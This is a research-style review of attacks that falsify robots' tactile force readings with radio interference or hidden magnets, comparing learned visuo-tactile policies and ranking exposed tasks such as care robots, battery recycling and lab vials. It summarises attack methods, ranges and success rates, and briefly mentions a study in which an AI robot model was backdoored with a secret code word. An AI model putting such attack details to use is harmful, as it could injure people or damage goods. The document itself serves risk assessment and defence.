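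Touch often improves performance considerably. *SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 74.3% on four simulated tasks with touch and 39.0% with vision alone. One simulated task in *OpenViTac* involves picking up a fragile chip without damaging it. The pretrained model π0.5 succeeded in 39% of attempts, and a version with touch succeeded in 69%. The gap was smaller on a real robot, where π0.5 succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts and the version with touch in 19 of 20.

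The benefit of touch also depends on what the cameras can see. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) tested OpenAI's general-purpose model as a robot policy. Touch raised its success rate by 17.5 percentage points on one set of tasks but by only 1.2 points on *OpenViTac*, possibly because *OpenViTac* provides more camera views.

These comparisons show how useful true readings are, but they don't measure the harm from false ones, because a policy that never had touch has learned to manage without it. A better test is to train a policy with touch, then replace its tactile input while it works. *TacInno* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) did this with five policies, giving each a fixed image from a sensor that was touching nothing. In the two simulated tasks, the robot had to grip a can or bottle firmly enough to lift it but loosely enough to let it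 rotate.

| Policy | Change in success rate, can | Change in success rate, bottle |
|---|---|---|
| TacInno-VLA | −100% | −95% |
| UniVTAC-ACT | −17% | −58% |
| SimpleTouch | −15% | −5% |
| FTP-1 | −15% | +27% |
| N0-VTLA | −5% | −8% |

The changes are relative to each policy's normal success rate, and some are based on only 25 attempts, so the smaller ones may be noise. The difference between the first policy, TacInno-VLA, and the rest is much too large to be noise. TacInno-VLA's success rate on the can fell from 88% to zero, while three of the others seemed to rely very little on their sensors in either task.

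Li, Lou and colleagues attribute this to how predictable touch usually is. When a gripper closes on a visible object, the sensor's reading can be roughly predicted from images and the robot's own movements, so a policy can learn to ignore the sensor. They trained TacInno-VLA to predict the part of the tactile signal that images and movements don't explain. This gave it the highest average success rate of the policies they compared, but also made it depend heavily on touch. Training robots to use touch better may therefore make them more vulnerable to false readings.

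The dependence was weaker on a real robot. Across four tasks, the false no-contact image cut TacInno-VLA's average success rate from 70.5% to 40.0%. A version that had never had touch succeeded 51.5% of the time, so a misleading sensor was worse than none. In *FELT* (2026), a policy given zeros in place of real touch readings also did worse than a vision-only policy on three of four tasks, although with only 20 attempts per task.

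Training a policy with some of its inputs randomly missing can reduce its dependence on touch. *CoTacWAM* (2026) describes a policy trained this way. Without touch, its success rate fell from 80% to 60% on wiping and from 85% to 55% on grasping tofu. It still succeeded more often than the other touch-based policies under the same conditions, but the 30-point drop on tofu is large, and grip force matters most in that task.

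### Why the sign rule may fail

A force-holding controller tightens its grip when the normal-force reading is too low and loosens it when the reading is too high, but a learned policy may not. Li, Lou and colleagues used a no-contact image, which amounts to an extreme under-reading and would make a force-holding controller squeeze up to its limit. Given this image, TacInno-VLA reached the can but failed to lift it. In a separate test on recorded demonstrations, the same image increased the error in the policy's gripper commands by 238%. That figure measures only the size of the error, so it doesn't show whether the policy squeezed too hard or too lightly.

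A policy learns which movement tends to follow a given combination of touch and vision. If the demonstrators usually lifted an object once the force had risen, a false rise might trigger an early lift instead of a looser grip. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra written guidance drawn from expert demonstrations. Under this guidance, if the sensor keeps deforming during an insertion without any progress, the robot should pull back and try a different position or angle. A false increase in force could therefore make the robot pull back from a hole it was about to enter.

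The size of the false reading may matter as much as its sign. *How Force Enters Matters* (2026) describes a test that varies the force input to a trained policy and records the resulting movement, to see whether the response grows or fades as force increases. If it fades, a large false force could have less effect than a moderate one. The response to readings far outside the training data is even harder to predict. When Kong and colleagues interfered with a sensor that fed a simple learned classifier, the classifier's precision and recall fell from about 0.95 to zero.

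No published study appears to have tested a VLA model with a deliberately falsified force reading while it held a fragile object. Most existing experiments remove touch or replace it with noise. *PredTac* (2026) comes closer by giving a simulated robot touch signals from other episodes, but it does not apply a bias of known size and sign. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) studies deliberate attacks on surgical robot policies, but only through their cameras, and leaves force to future work. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) provides some evidence that misleading touch can affect behaviour even without an attacker, since it found that touch-based policies sometimes reacted to signals that did not reliably indicate the state of the task.

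The hardware adds to the uncertainty because many of these policies, including TacInno-VLA, use camera-based tactile sensors, which the 2026 attacks did not target. Wang and colleagues have not yet tested whether radio interference affects these sensors.

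## What have experiments on robots shown?

Only two studies have tested these attacks on physical robots, and both used simple force-holding controllers rather than learned policies. In *GhostTac*, Wang and colleagues used radio signals to make a robot hand squeeze too hard or let go. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang and colleagues used hidden magnets to do the same to a gripper, and also made a humanoid robot knock over a vase. In *Phantom Force*, a three-page preliminary paper, Kong and colleagues measured false readings on a real sensor but only simulated a robot's grip.

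These experiments leave little doubt that a false reading can make a robot drop or crush something, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The evidence is somewhat better for dropping than for crushing, because the only detailed success rate comes from trials in which the sensor read too high, an error that can make a robot loosen its grip.

### The robots and the trials

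Wang and colleagues used a research arm carrying a commercial robot hand with built-in tactile sensors. Their controller kept the measured force between two thresholds. They switched on the interference during the grasping motion and counted an attack as successful if the object visibly deformed or the hand released it.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a magnetic sensor to the inner side of a small arm's gripper and another to the back of a Unitree G1's hand. Each robot followed a fixed path towards an object that carried a magnetic tag under a printed QR code. The researchers chose a PaXini sensor because it had resisted stray magnetic fields better than its XELA competitor, so an unusually weak product can't explain their results.

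| Trial | Runs without interference | Runs with interference | Result with interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: hand gripping objects | No count given | 10 | Silicone hand and paper cup deformed; infusion device and glass bottles dropped |
| Wang and colleagues: slip detector | 20 | 10 for each type of error | Wrong output every time |
| Zhang and colleagues: gripper, reading too high | 20, all successful | 20 at each grip position | Box dropped |
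| Zhang and colleagues: gripper, reading too low | The same 20 | No count given | Box crushed |
| Zhang and colleagues: humanoid, reading too high | 20, all successful | No count given | Hand retreated before contact |
| Zhang and colleagues: humanoid, reading too low | The same 20 | No count given | Vase toppled |
| Kong and colleagues: simulated grip | None | One run shown | Reading fell to zero; true force unchanged |

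These samples are small. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, since an attack with that rate would still succeed in all ten trials about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they divided the ten grasping trials among the objects, so the hand may have gripped some of them only a few times. Still, the difference from normal operation is far too large to be chance, at least for the paper box, which the gripper moved safely in all 20 runs without an attack.

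A more important limit is that both teams wrote or adapted the controllers themselves, and neither tested a manufacturer's own grasping software. The trials show what happens when a simple controller acts on sensor readings without checking them. A commercial robot may or may not run extra checks that would have caught the error.

### How large the errors were

Before the grasping trials, Wang and colleagues tested 15 tactile sensors from eight manufacturers. Ten were separate modules and five came from two robot hands. For each sensor, they searched for the signal that produced the largest stable error, so their figures apply to a well-prepared attacker rather than one who guesses at the signal.

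They made all 15 sensors read both too high and too low, though they counted any error larger than the sensor's normal noise, which is a low threshold. Most of the errors were much larger. All but two of the sensors over-read by more than 100 g (about 1 N) at a single sensing point, and all but two under-read by more than 100 g.

The largest over-reading also exceeded the largest under-reading on 13 of the 15 sensors, often several times over. An attacker targeting a randomly chosen sensor would therefore probably find it easier to loosen a grip than to tighten it. Part of the difference may come from the test itself, since many sensors can't report a force below zero, so their readings can fall by no more than the load on them.

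Some errors were implausibly large. One sensor with 36 sensing points reported an average of 4.8 kg per point, or about 173 kg in total. A robot could easily reject such a reading, but an attacker can use a weaker signal to produce a more believable one.

On 12 of the sensors, all of which were resistive and had grids, the researchers could also choose the position and width of the false contact and make it drift. The study doesn't show this kind of control on a capacitive sensor. Of the 13 sensors vulnerable to denial of service, nine failed in all ten attempts and the other four in six to nine.

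Zhang and colleagues tested fewer products. Besides the PaXini palm sensor, they held the same small magnet 10 mm from two other PaXini models. The fingertip model gave a steady false reading of 1.31 N and the finger-pad model 1.05 N, compared with 1.53 N for the palm model. These figures combine the errors in all three directions, so the false normal force may have been smaller. They didn't try the fingertip or finger-pad model on a robot, but the results make it unlikely that the palm sensor had an isolated defect.

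### Dropped objects

In a normal run of the magnet trials, the gripper touched the box after about 5 seconds and reached its target force of 1.3 N after 6.5 seconds. When a tag made the sensor read too high, the sensor began reporting a force at 4.1 seconds, and its reading reached the target at 4.5 seconds. The gripper stopped closing, and the controller then checked whether the grip was stable. The check used the same false readings, so the grip passed. The arm moved off with the box barely held and dropped it on the way.

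The abstract of *PhantomTac* attributes dropping to false shear force and crushing to false normal force, but Zhang and colleagues falsified the normal force in both the gripping and the vase experiments. The robot dropped the box because that force read too high. The team also produced false shear readings in bench tests. It is reasonable to predict that these would loosen a real robot's grip if its controller uses shear to set the grip, but the robot trials did not show this.

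Wang and colleagues made their robot hand drop an intravenous infusion device and glass bottles. With a plastic bottle, they found that the hand let go once the palm sensor's total over-reading passed 784 g (about 7.7 N), an average of 7 g at each of the sensor's 112 sensing points. In the earlier bench test, the same type of sensor had over-read by an average of 2,130 g per point, about 300 times as much.

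Kong and colleagues' bench test also suggests that interference could make a robot drop objects. They pressed calibrated weights onto the fingertip sensor. Without interference, the reported and true forces were practically identical, but with it, the reported force averaged 9.2 times the true force. The abstract gives the change in the force's direction as 65°, while the average alignment score in the results corresponds to about 56°. With either angle, the normal (perpendicular) part of the reading would be roughly four to five times too high, and a simple force-holding controller would loosen its grip.

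But the ratio varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.9. Since it can't be negative, some readings were probably close to the true force or even below it. The robot might drop the object on one attempt and hold it normally on the next.

### Crushed and toppled objects

Crushing the plastic bottle took 2.9 times the error needed to drop it. Wang and colleagues report that the hand visibly squeezed the bottle once the total under-reading passed 2,240 g (about 22 N), or 20 g per sensing point. The ratio is close to the one for the example box in the previous section only by coincidence, but a target near the bottom of the safe range may explain the difference between the two errors here too.

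The robot hand also deformed a paper cup and a silicone model of a human hand. Wang and colleagues mention human injury as a possible consequence of their attack, and the silicone hand was their closest test of this. The trial shows that the robot squeezed harder than intended, but it doesn't show that the grip could injure someone, because they didn't report the force on the silicone hand, and silicone can deform visibly under a grip that would only be uncomfortable for a person.

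In the magnet trials, an under-reading made the gripper stop late. The reading rose slowly and reached the target after about 9 seconds, 2.5 seconds later than normal. By then the gripper had crushed the box. Zhang and colleagues don't report the true force at which this happened, so the trial can't show how closely a real grip follows the formula T − b.

Their timings suggest that the error was not constant. The sensor began reporting a force at about 4 seconds, a second before the fingers normally touched the box. A constant under-reading should have delayed the first reading instead. In the vase test, the first reading also came early, at 2 seconds instead of 2.5. The tag may have raised the reading slightly as the sensor approached and lowered it only at close range. The researchers don't discuss this, and small differences between runs could also explain the early readings.

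The vase test had a similar outcome. In a normal run, the humanoid's hand touched the vase at about 2.5 seconds and stopped 0.2 seconds later, early enough that the vase only wobbled. When the reading was too low, the hand kept pushing until the vase fell at about 4.7 seconds. When the reading was too high, it reached the threshold at 2.3 seconds, and the hand retreated without touching anything.

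The simulation in *Phantom Force* adds very little to this evidence, because the true force stayed at about 35 N after the reading fell, and nothing was crushed. Kong and colleagues' bench test doesn't support the assumed drop in the reading, because it mostly produced readings that were too high. The crushing is an inference from how such controllers normally behave, and the other two teams' physical trials are much better evidence for it.

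### False slip and false materials

Wang and colleagues' slip detector reported false slips and missed real ones in every repeat, but the researchers didn't connect its output to the grip, so the trials can't show whether these errors would have caused damage. A real controller might have prevented damage by limiting how much force it adds after each reported slip.

The material test has the same gap. Wang and colleagues computed which false pressure pattern would most confuse their classifier, then reproduced it with radio signals while the sensor slid across each material. This attack required more preparation than the grasping attacks, and its effect is less certain because the robot didn't use the classifier's result to choose its grip.

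### Distance and position

Researchers took most of the radio interference measurements within tens of centimetres of the sensor. At 10 cm, an attacker would hardly need to aim the antenna, because the signal still shifted the reading when the researchers moved the antenna up to 60° above or below the direct line. With the antenna 90° to the side, the signal added 310 g to the reading.

The bottle-squeezing trial at 3 m used a dedicated long-range antenna and produced an error of 426 g per sensing point. Between six and ten points touched the bottle, for a total error of about 2,600–4,300 g. Squeezing the bottle required 2,240 g. With six points in contact, the error exceeded that by only 14%, so 3 m was probably close to the limit for that bottle and equipment. A more delicate object would require a smaller error and might be vulnerable from farther away.

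Wang and colleagues give no trial counts for the test at 3 m or for those through a window, a wooden door and a wall. The tests show that an attack from another room is possible, but not that it is reliable. The researchers also don't report the wall's material or thickness, which would matter a great deal.

For magnets, the main uncertainty is where the finger will land. Zhang and colleagues moved the grip from its planned position in 1 mm steps, up to 11 mm in each of four directions, and made 20 grasps at each step. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at offsets of up to 8 mm and became less reliable from 9 mm. One failure in 20 grasps would be a success rate of exactly 95%, so "more than 95%", taken literally, means the attack never failed at offsets of up to 8 mm.

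This is the most carefully measured result in the three studies, but it covers only tags that made the sensor read too high. The abstract gives the 95% figure without that qualification, and the figure is not the probability that a tag will crush a parcel.

Whether an 8 mm margin is enough depends on the robot. Zhang and colleagues note that some factory arms return to the same position within a few hundredths of a millimetre, and they cite a mobile robot that located objects for itself with an average error below 6 mm. A tag could therefore work on most grasps despite either machine's errors, if the attacker had correctly predicted the intended grip. That assumption is reasonable for identical boxes on a production line, but much less so for a household robot that might pick up a mug by the handle, the rim or the side.

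### What none of the studies tested

None of the experiments involved hazardous contents. The infusion device and the medical bottle suggest a hospital, where dropping a vial of a toxic drug would be far more serious than dropping a paper box, but the researchers report only what happened to the objects. They didn't measure how a container's contents would change the force needed to break it.

None of them tested injury to a person either. Evidence that a compromised robot could cause injuries comes from a different kind of attack. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes computer scientists who planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger, in an AI model and activated it with a secret code word. That attack changes what the robot tries to do, whereas a false force reading changes how hard it presses during its normal task. The injury risk from a false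 reading therefore depends much more on the task and the gripper's strength.

A certified force limit might have prevented some of the damage, but none of the experiments tested one. Zhang and colleagues used soft operating limits and emergency stops to protect the people in the laboratory, but they don't give the limits' values and didn't test whether a tighter limit would have saved the box. Wang and colleagues don't report a separate limit on the hand's force during their grasping trials.

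The studies also lack a working cross-check, which would compare the tactile reading with an independent signal such as motor current. Zhang and colleagues propose one and explain how it might recognise both kinds of error, but they didn't build it. Wang and colleagues discuss combining touch with vision and looking for suspicious patterns, but they didn't test either idea. The attacks' high success rates were therefore measured on robots with no such defence, and we can't tell from them how much a defence would help.

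No one tested whether a human supervisor would notice in time. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* offers a rough comparison from attacks on the cameras of surgical robots, where observers took seconds to notice an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' trials, the gripper crushed the box within about 4 seconds of the normal moment of contact, and the vase fell about 2 seconds after the hand would normally have touched it. Someone watching closely might have saved the box, but probably not the vase.

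### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Web and news searches in December 2026 found no report of anyone falsifying a robot's touch readings outside a laboratory. Coverage of the magnetic attack, such as *PhantomTac Attack Tricks Robots Into Dropping or Crushing Objects* (Ahmed, 2026), describes a demonstration by researchers. The searches did not directly cover incident databases or the records of the US agencies responsible for medical devices, workplace safety and cybersecurity, so a case could exist there.

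The searches did find several accidents in which robots hurt people or put them at risk, but none of the reports mentions an attacker:

- At a Tesla factory in Texas in 2021, a robot pinned an engineer and drew blood with its claws. Fortune (2023), citing an earlier report by The Information, explains that the engineer had not realised the robot was still switched on.
- At a festival in Tianjin, a Unitree H1 humanoid lunged at a visitor who had offered a handshake. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to a programming or sensor error.
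- In Chengdu, a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator and injured them during a public demonstration, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), which describes it as a malfunction.
- In India, a factory robot fell on a worker and killed them after what the AI Incident Database's *Manufacturing Robot Failure Caused Factory Worker's Death in India* calls a "sensor snag".

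The last case shows why incident records may be a poor way to find spoofing. Nothing suggests that an attacker caused the death, but a successful attack on a sensor could leave an equally brief record. Investigators would have to look for a magnet or transmitter, and they have little reason to when a faulty sensor seems to explain the accident.

Companies may also keep attacks secret. In an article on collaborative robots, which work alongside people, Geer quotes an expert who says that several cyberattacks have been reported but that the details often stay private. Nothing in the article indicates that any of these attacks involved touch.

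The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring, because a wave of robots dropping parcels or breaking goods would be hard to hide. It is better evidence that such attacks are rare today than that they would be difficult to carry out, since the three studies only appeared in 2026 and attackers currently have few targets. A robot must both depend on touch and be within a stranger's reach.

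## Which tasks are most exposed?

Care robots that touch people are the most worrying case, because a false force reading could plausibly make one hurt somebody, and a stranger could often get close enough to cause the false reading. Battery dismantling is second, but considerably less exposed. In most other tasks, at least one condition an attacker needs is largely missing. For example, anyone can post a parcel, but many parcel-sorting robots lift by suction and don't control grip force.

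This ranking is mostly judgement, since the attack studies didn't measure how often a false reading would cause harm in any of these jobs.

### Five criteria

Exposure means that an attack would work, and severity means that it would matter. Exposure depends on three things:

- whether the robot uses a tactile reading to set its grip
- how narrow the safe grip range is, compared with the errors an attacker can produce
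- whether a stranger can come within a few metres during the grasp, or handle the object beforehand

Severity depends on two more:

- how bad a crush or a drop would be
- whether a person could step in, either to stop the robot or to contain the damage

An attack on the grip requires all three exposure conditions, so each task's overall rating in the table is the lowest of its three ratings, with a narrow range counted as high. The harm column describes a bad but plausible case, not a typical one. A dagger marks a rating based partly on measurements or published designs. The other ratings are judgements, and all ratings describe robots as used in 2025–2026.

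| Task | Reliance on touch | Safe grip range | Strangers' access | Exposure | Harm | Can a person step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care robots touching people | High | Narrow | High | High | High | Only if someone is with the patient |
| Battery handling and recycling | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High† | Before the cell overheats, rarely after |
| Food picking | Medium† | Narrow† | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes, by discarding damaged food |
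| Laboratory vials | Low | Wide | Low | Low | High† | Too late to catch a vial, but can contain a spill |
| Surgery with force feedback | Medium | Narrow | Low | Low | High | Yes, the surgeon controls the instruments |
| Nuclear or chemical remote handling | Low | Medium | Low | Low | High | Can stop the arm, but not enter |
| Hospital and pharmacy work | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Usually |
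| Parcel sorting and stowing | Low† | Wide† | High | Low | Low† | Yes |

### Care robots

Wang and colleagues assume the target robot does housework or looks after patients. A passer-by with a transmitter would be hard to keep out of a care home because visitors come and go, and a robot there might spend a long time beside one bed. A magnet seems less practical, since the attacker would have to hide it in clothing or bedding and predict where the robot's fingers would land.

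A robot needs touch more when it holds a person than when it holds a box, because people move, sleeves hide the arm underneath, and a camera can't show how hard a hand is pressing. The forces are also larger than in most of the examples so far. An adult's forearm and hand weigh roughly 1.5 kg. If a robot held that weight purely by squeezing, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would need about 15 N per finger. If its sensor read 22 N too low, the error at which Wang and colleagues' robot hand visibly squeezed a plastic bottle, the grip would rise to 37 N.

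Whether 37 N would injure someone depends on the contact area and on how frail the person is. If the robot cradles the arm from below, though, it barely needs to squeeze, so the friction formula no longer matters.

The high rating is based on this reasoning and on the layout of homes and hospitals, not on accident records. The person in the robot's grip may be the only one in the room, and may be unable to reach a stop button. Few robots hold people with force-controlled hands today, so few people are at risk, but that number could grow quickly if household and care robots become common.

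### A crushed battery

A lithium-ion cell can turn a grip error into a fire. The chain has five steps:

1. The tactile sensor under-reads or sticks at zero, so the controller tightens the grip.
2. The casing gives way. *State of Charge Dependent Mechanical Integrity Behavior of 18650 Lithium-ion Batteries* describes slow sideways compression of 18650 cells, the metal cylinders found in many laptops and power tools. The force rose gently while gaps inside the cell closed, then steeply. It dropped once when the shell buckled and again when the skin fractured.
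3. The separator tears. This thin film keeps the positive and negative electrodes apart, and without it they touch and short-circuit inside the cell.
4. The short circuit heats the cell, and the heat starts chemical reactions that release more heat. This is thermal runaway. The cell may leak, smoke or burn, according to *Experimental analysis and safety assessment of thermal runaway behavior*.
5. The heat may spread to neighbouring cells, so one damaged cell can set fire to a pack or a collection bin.

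The later steps of the chain are well established. *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries* lists accidental drops and excessive compression during assembly among the causes of crushing damage to batteries, so the chain can start in a factory as well as in a car crash.

It is much less clear that an ordinary gripper can get past the second step. Crush tests on metal-cased cells typically involve thousands of newtons, far more than a small electric gripper can apply. Pouch cells, with their soft foil casing, look more vulnerable, but the same review describes tests in which Hahn and colleagues clamped them at up to 0.5 megapascals before crushing them. A gripper with pads 2 cm square would have to press with 200 N to reach that pressure.

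This comparison is rough because a clamp supports the whole face of a cell, while a gripper presses on a small patch and can bend the cell. A hard fingertip edge concentrates the force further. There still seems to be some margin, since in *Performance Analysis of Indentation Punch on High Energy Lithium Pouch Cells*, a rounded punch did not cause a short circuit as soon as it began to load the cell. A bias of a few newtons is therefore unlikely to start a fire, though a strong industrial gripper with a dead sensor might.

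Damage without a fire may be the more likely outcome. *Research on Electrochemical Responses of Lithium-Ion Battery for 3C Consumer Electronics* lists deformed casings, damaged electrodes, unsteady voltage and local heating among the effects of mechanical abuse. A robot on an assembly line could pass a damaged cell to the next station, and the cell might later fail in someone's phone. An electrical test could catch some of these cells, giving people a chance to intervene before they overheat.

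Releasing a battery cell that has begun to fail isn't clearly safer than holding it. In Hahn and colleagues' tests, removing the clamping pressure delayed thermal runaway by about 19% but nearly doubled the amount of combustible gas released.

Robots that take batteries apart are still largely a research subject, and they vary in how much they rely on measured force. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a review of automated electronics recycling, describes learned policies that use force feedback to pry batteries out of devices and separate glued sheets. One study in the review suggests that compact force data helps more than detailed tactile images. By contrast, *Vision-Guided Dual-Arm Humanoid Robotic Disassembly of End-of-Life 18650 Lithium-ion Battery Packs* (2026) gives force settings chosen in advance. The robot uses an 80% setting to steady the cell holder without crushing it, and cuts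 the force by 10% so that cells slide out while the shell stays in the grip. If the gripper applies those settings without adjusting them, a false touch reading won't affect how hard it grips.

Recycling plants accept discarded goods from strangers, so someone could hide a magnet on an old battery pack. But access gets a medium rating rather than a high one because packs arrive in every position, which makes it hard to predict how the robot will grip them.

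### Food

Food has some of the narrowest safe grip ranges measured. Han's ranges for tofu, a marshmallow and a blueberry were only about 1 N wide, much less than the 4.2 N of false force that Zhang and colleagues produced with one thin magnet.

Reliance on touch is harder to rate. When Wu and colleagues had real robots pick up a fragile chip, the five policies without touch succeeded in 12 to 17 of 20 attempts, and the two with touch each succeeded in 19. Touch helped, but cameras and training accounted for most of the success. A false reading could still be worse than none, as it was in some of the tests on learned policies.

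Few grippers in use appear to regulate force as finely as soft fruit requires. UT Austin's *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip* notes that very few robotic grippers can detect slip, though the university's own research gripper can. Its flexible fingers contain air channels, and small sensors measure how the air pressure changes as the fingers bend. It succeeded in 91.9% of single attempts on 31 objects, including raspberries and crisps, and recognised 93% of slips with no false alarms. The air channels have no magnet whose field an attacker could imitate, though the sensors' electronics might still pick up radio interference. The 2026 attack studies didn't test this kind of sensor.

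An attacker's access to the robot depends on the setting. A harvesting robot may work in an open field where a stranger can walk up to it, while a food factory is usually closed to visitors. Packaged food, however, has labels that can hide a magnet, unlike loose fruit.

Food has a narrower grip range than batteries but ranks below them because the usual harm is minor, such as a bruised strawberry. A broken glass jar would be worse, because fragments could contaminate a whole batch and some could reach a customer.

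### A dropped vial

A laboratory or pharmacy robot is more likely to cause serious harm by dropping a glass container than by crushing it:

1. The sensor over-reads, so the gripper stops closing early or loosens its hold.
2. The vial slips as the arm moves. A fall of 1 m takes about 0.45 seconds, so nobody is likely to catch it. A fall of 5 cm onto the robot's work surface has only a twentieth of the energy.
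3. The glass breaks or the cap comes off.
4. The contents escape. Large drops land on nearby surfaces and small ones stay in the air. A toxic liquid may also evaporate, and a powder may drift.
5. Someone inhales or touches the contents, unless a cabinet or the ventilation captures them first.

Several studies have measured the fourth step with harmless microbes or tracer particles, and their estimates of how much becomes airborne differ. Ravnholdt, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) dropped an open tray of liquid samples containing a virus that infects only bacteria (*Virology laboratory biohazards*). The fall put about 12,000 times as much infectious virus into each litre of air as a single transfer with a small pipette did.

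That ratio exaggerates the effect of the fall because the liquid in the tray was about 800 times as concentrated as the liquid in the pipetting test. If the release grows in proportion to concentration, using the same liquid in both tests would have given a ratio of about 15. With three repeats, the difference in infectious virus wasn't statistically significant, although the difference in total viral material was. The chamber held only about 67 litres of air and was built to catch as much of the release as possible, so Ravnholdt and colleagues treat their figures as a worst case.

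Liu, Lv and colleagues (2023) found a smaller ratio in *Three Experimental Common High-Risk Procedures*. They measured an average of 1,108 colony-forming units (a count of live bacteria) per cubic metre of air after dropping a flask of harmless bacteria from 1.2 m, compared with about 250 for repeated pipetting. They don't say whether the flask was glass or whether it broke.

*Operative and Technical Modifications to the Coriolis® µ Air Sampler* reports the most reassuring result, from a test in a high-containment laboratory that had not yet opened. Dropping a container with half a litre of water and fluorescent beads raised particle counts only marginally near the floor and undetectably at bench height. Dilution probably explains much of the contrast with Ravnholdt and colleagues' results, since even a small room of 30 m³ holds about 450 times as much air as their chamber.

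Where the vial falls therefore matters as much as what is in it. *Microbial Aerosols Generated from Standard Microbiological Laboratory Procedures* reports that a dropped sample tube caused more countable splashes than any other process tested, but concludes in its risk assessment that a working safety cabinet should contain the airborne release from every process. The high harm rating in the table applies to a container that breaks outside such a cabinet. A break inside one would usually mean lost samples and a careful clean-up.

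Accidents of this kind also cause only a small share of laboratory infections. Ravnholdt and colleagues cite a review in which 101 of 125 laboratory infections linked to airborne microbes followed routine procedures rather than a distinct accident. *A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* describes early studies that found blending, centrifuging and pipetting released large amounts of aerosol. But routine work is far more common than dropped containers, so these counts don't show that one drop is less dangerous than one routine task.

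Laboratory robots have low exposure because they usually handle the same few containers, so operators can choose a fixed grip for each. A 20 g vial with a friction coefficient of 0.5 needs only about 0.2 N per finger, and rigid glass should tolerate much more. Even if the robot did regulate its grip by touch, with a target of 5 N, a reading 4 N too high would leave an actual grip of 1 N, still five times the minimum. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes or chemicals also keep strangers out, although suppliers' packaging still comes in.

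### Hospitals

Much the same applies to the enclosed robots that some hospital pharmacies use to prepare cancer drugs. They work with a known set of vials and syringes, and a broken vial would mostly contaminate the inside of the machine.

Wards are different because visitors can walk past a robot. Most robots there carry supplies and do little grasping, so they rely little on touch for now. If they start handling infusion equipment at the bedside, like the device in Wang and colleagues' trials, the exposure rating should rise to at least medium. A nurse could usually replace a dropped device, but a patient who depends on a continuous drug can't wait as long for the replacement.

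### Surgery and shielded cells

Intuitive's da Vinci 5, a surgical robot that US regulators cleared in 2024, can measure force at its instruments and let the surgeon feel it through the hand controls. A false reading would therefore reach a person rather than an automatic grip controller. If the reading were too low, the surgeon might pull harder on a stitch or on tissue, and it can take little extra force to tear either one.

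The surgeon also watches the tissue on a screen and can stop at once, which limits the reliance on touch. This protection is imperfect, since observers in the telesurgery study took seconds to notice an attack on the cameras. Access is the stronger barrier, because an attacker would have to get a transmitter into or right beside an operating theatre, or tamper with sterile equipment. Someone who could do either would have simpler ways to cause harm.

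Nuclear workers handle highly radioactive material in shielded rooms called hot cells. Many still use mechanical arms that run through the wall and carry force to the operator's hands by cables or metal tapes. These arms have no electronic force reading to falsify. Powered arms may have one, but the cell's thick concrete and steel would weaken a radio signal from outside, and nobody can simply walk in and attach a magnet.

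The table rates the harm as high because the consequences could be grave if material escaped. But the walls, which keep attackers out, would also contain most releases. A dropped container would more likely lead to a long and expensive recovery, because nobody can enter to pick it up. Sealed enclosures for toxic chemicals carry similar risks, but their walls are thinner and clean-up is easier.

### Parcels and warehouse stock

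Parcels are the easiest objects here for a stranger to reach, and their labels could hide a magnet, but the robot arms that handle them lack a sense of touch. Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026 but only a few thousand arms that pick up items or parcels, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with the head of Amazon's robotics business. Amazon's parcel-sorting arm, Robin, lifts envelopes and boxes with eight suction cups, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026). Two other arms, Cardinal and Sparrow, also combine suction with cameras, according to eWeek's *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot with Sense of Touch*.

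Vulcan, a newer Amazon robot that stocks shelves and picks items from them, uses force sensors. Amazon says the robot uses them to measure how firmly it is holding an item and keep its grip below the point of damage. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon shelf-stocking robot whose paddles and extendable plank match the company's description of Vulcan. But that robot's controller uses a load cell, a type of force sensor, to hold its grip at 80 N for every item, heavy or light.

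This crude setting works surprisingly well. In 100,000 attempts at a real warehouse, the robot damaged items in 244, and about a tenth of those cases (roughly 24) were lightweight boxes crushed in the gripper. For nearly everything else, 80 N was evidently within the safe grip range. The setting also leaves a large margin for error. If an attacker added 4.2 N to the reading, the true grip would fall by about 5%, to 75.8 N. Even that error is hypothetical, because none of the three 2026 attack studies tested a load cell like this one.

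Drops were more common and mostly harmless. Items fell to the floor in 3,767 attempts, sometimes because the robot knocked them off the shelf. Falls caused just over a quarter of the damage cases, so only about one fall in 60 damaged anything. Staff also keep liquids away from the robot, which prevents the worst spills.

Hudson and colleagues write that the system is commercially viable only if damage stays very rare. But an attacker using magnets would need about 244 successful tags per 100,000 items just to double the damage rate.

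A few attacks could easily go unnoticed among ordinary failures. According to 虎嗅网, Amazon's Vulcan robot took an item off a shelf in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts in the first three months of 2025, and people dealt with the failures. Live Science's *Amazon's new warehouse robot has a 'sense of touch'* reports that Vulcan can also request help when it can't move an item. These arrangements limit the harm from a bad grasp but also give staff little reason to investigate one.

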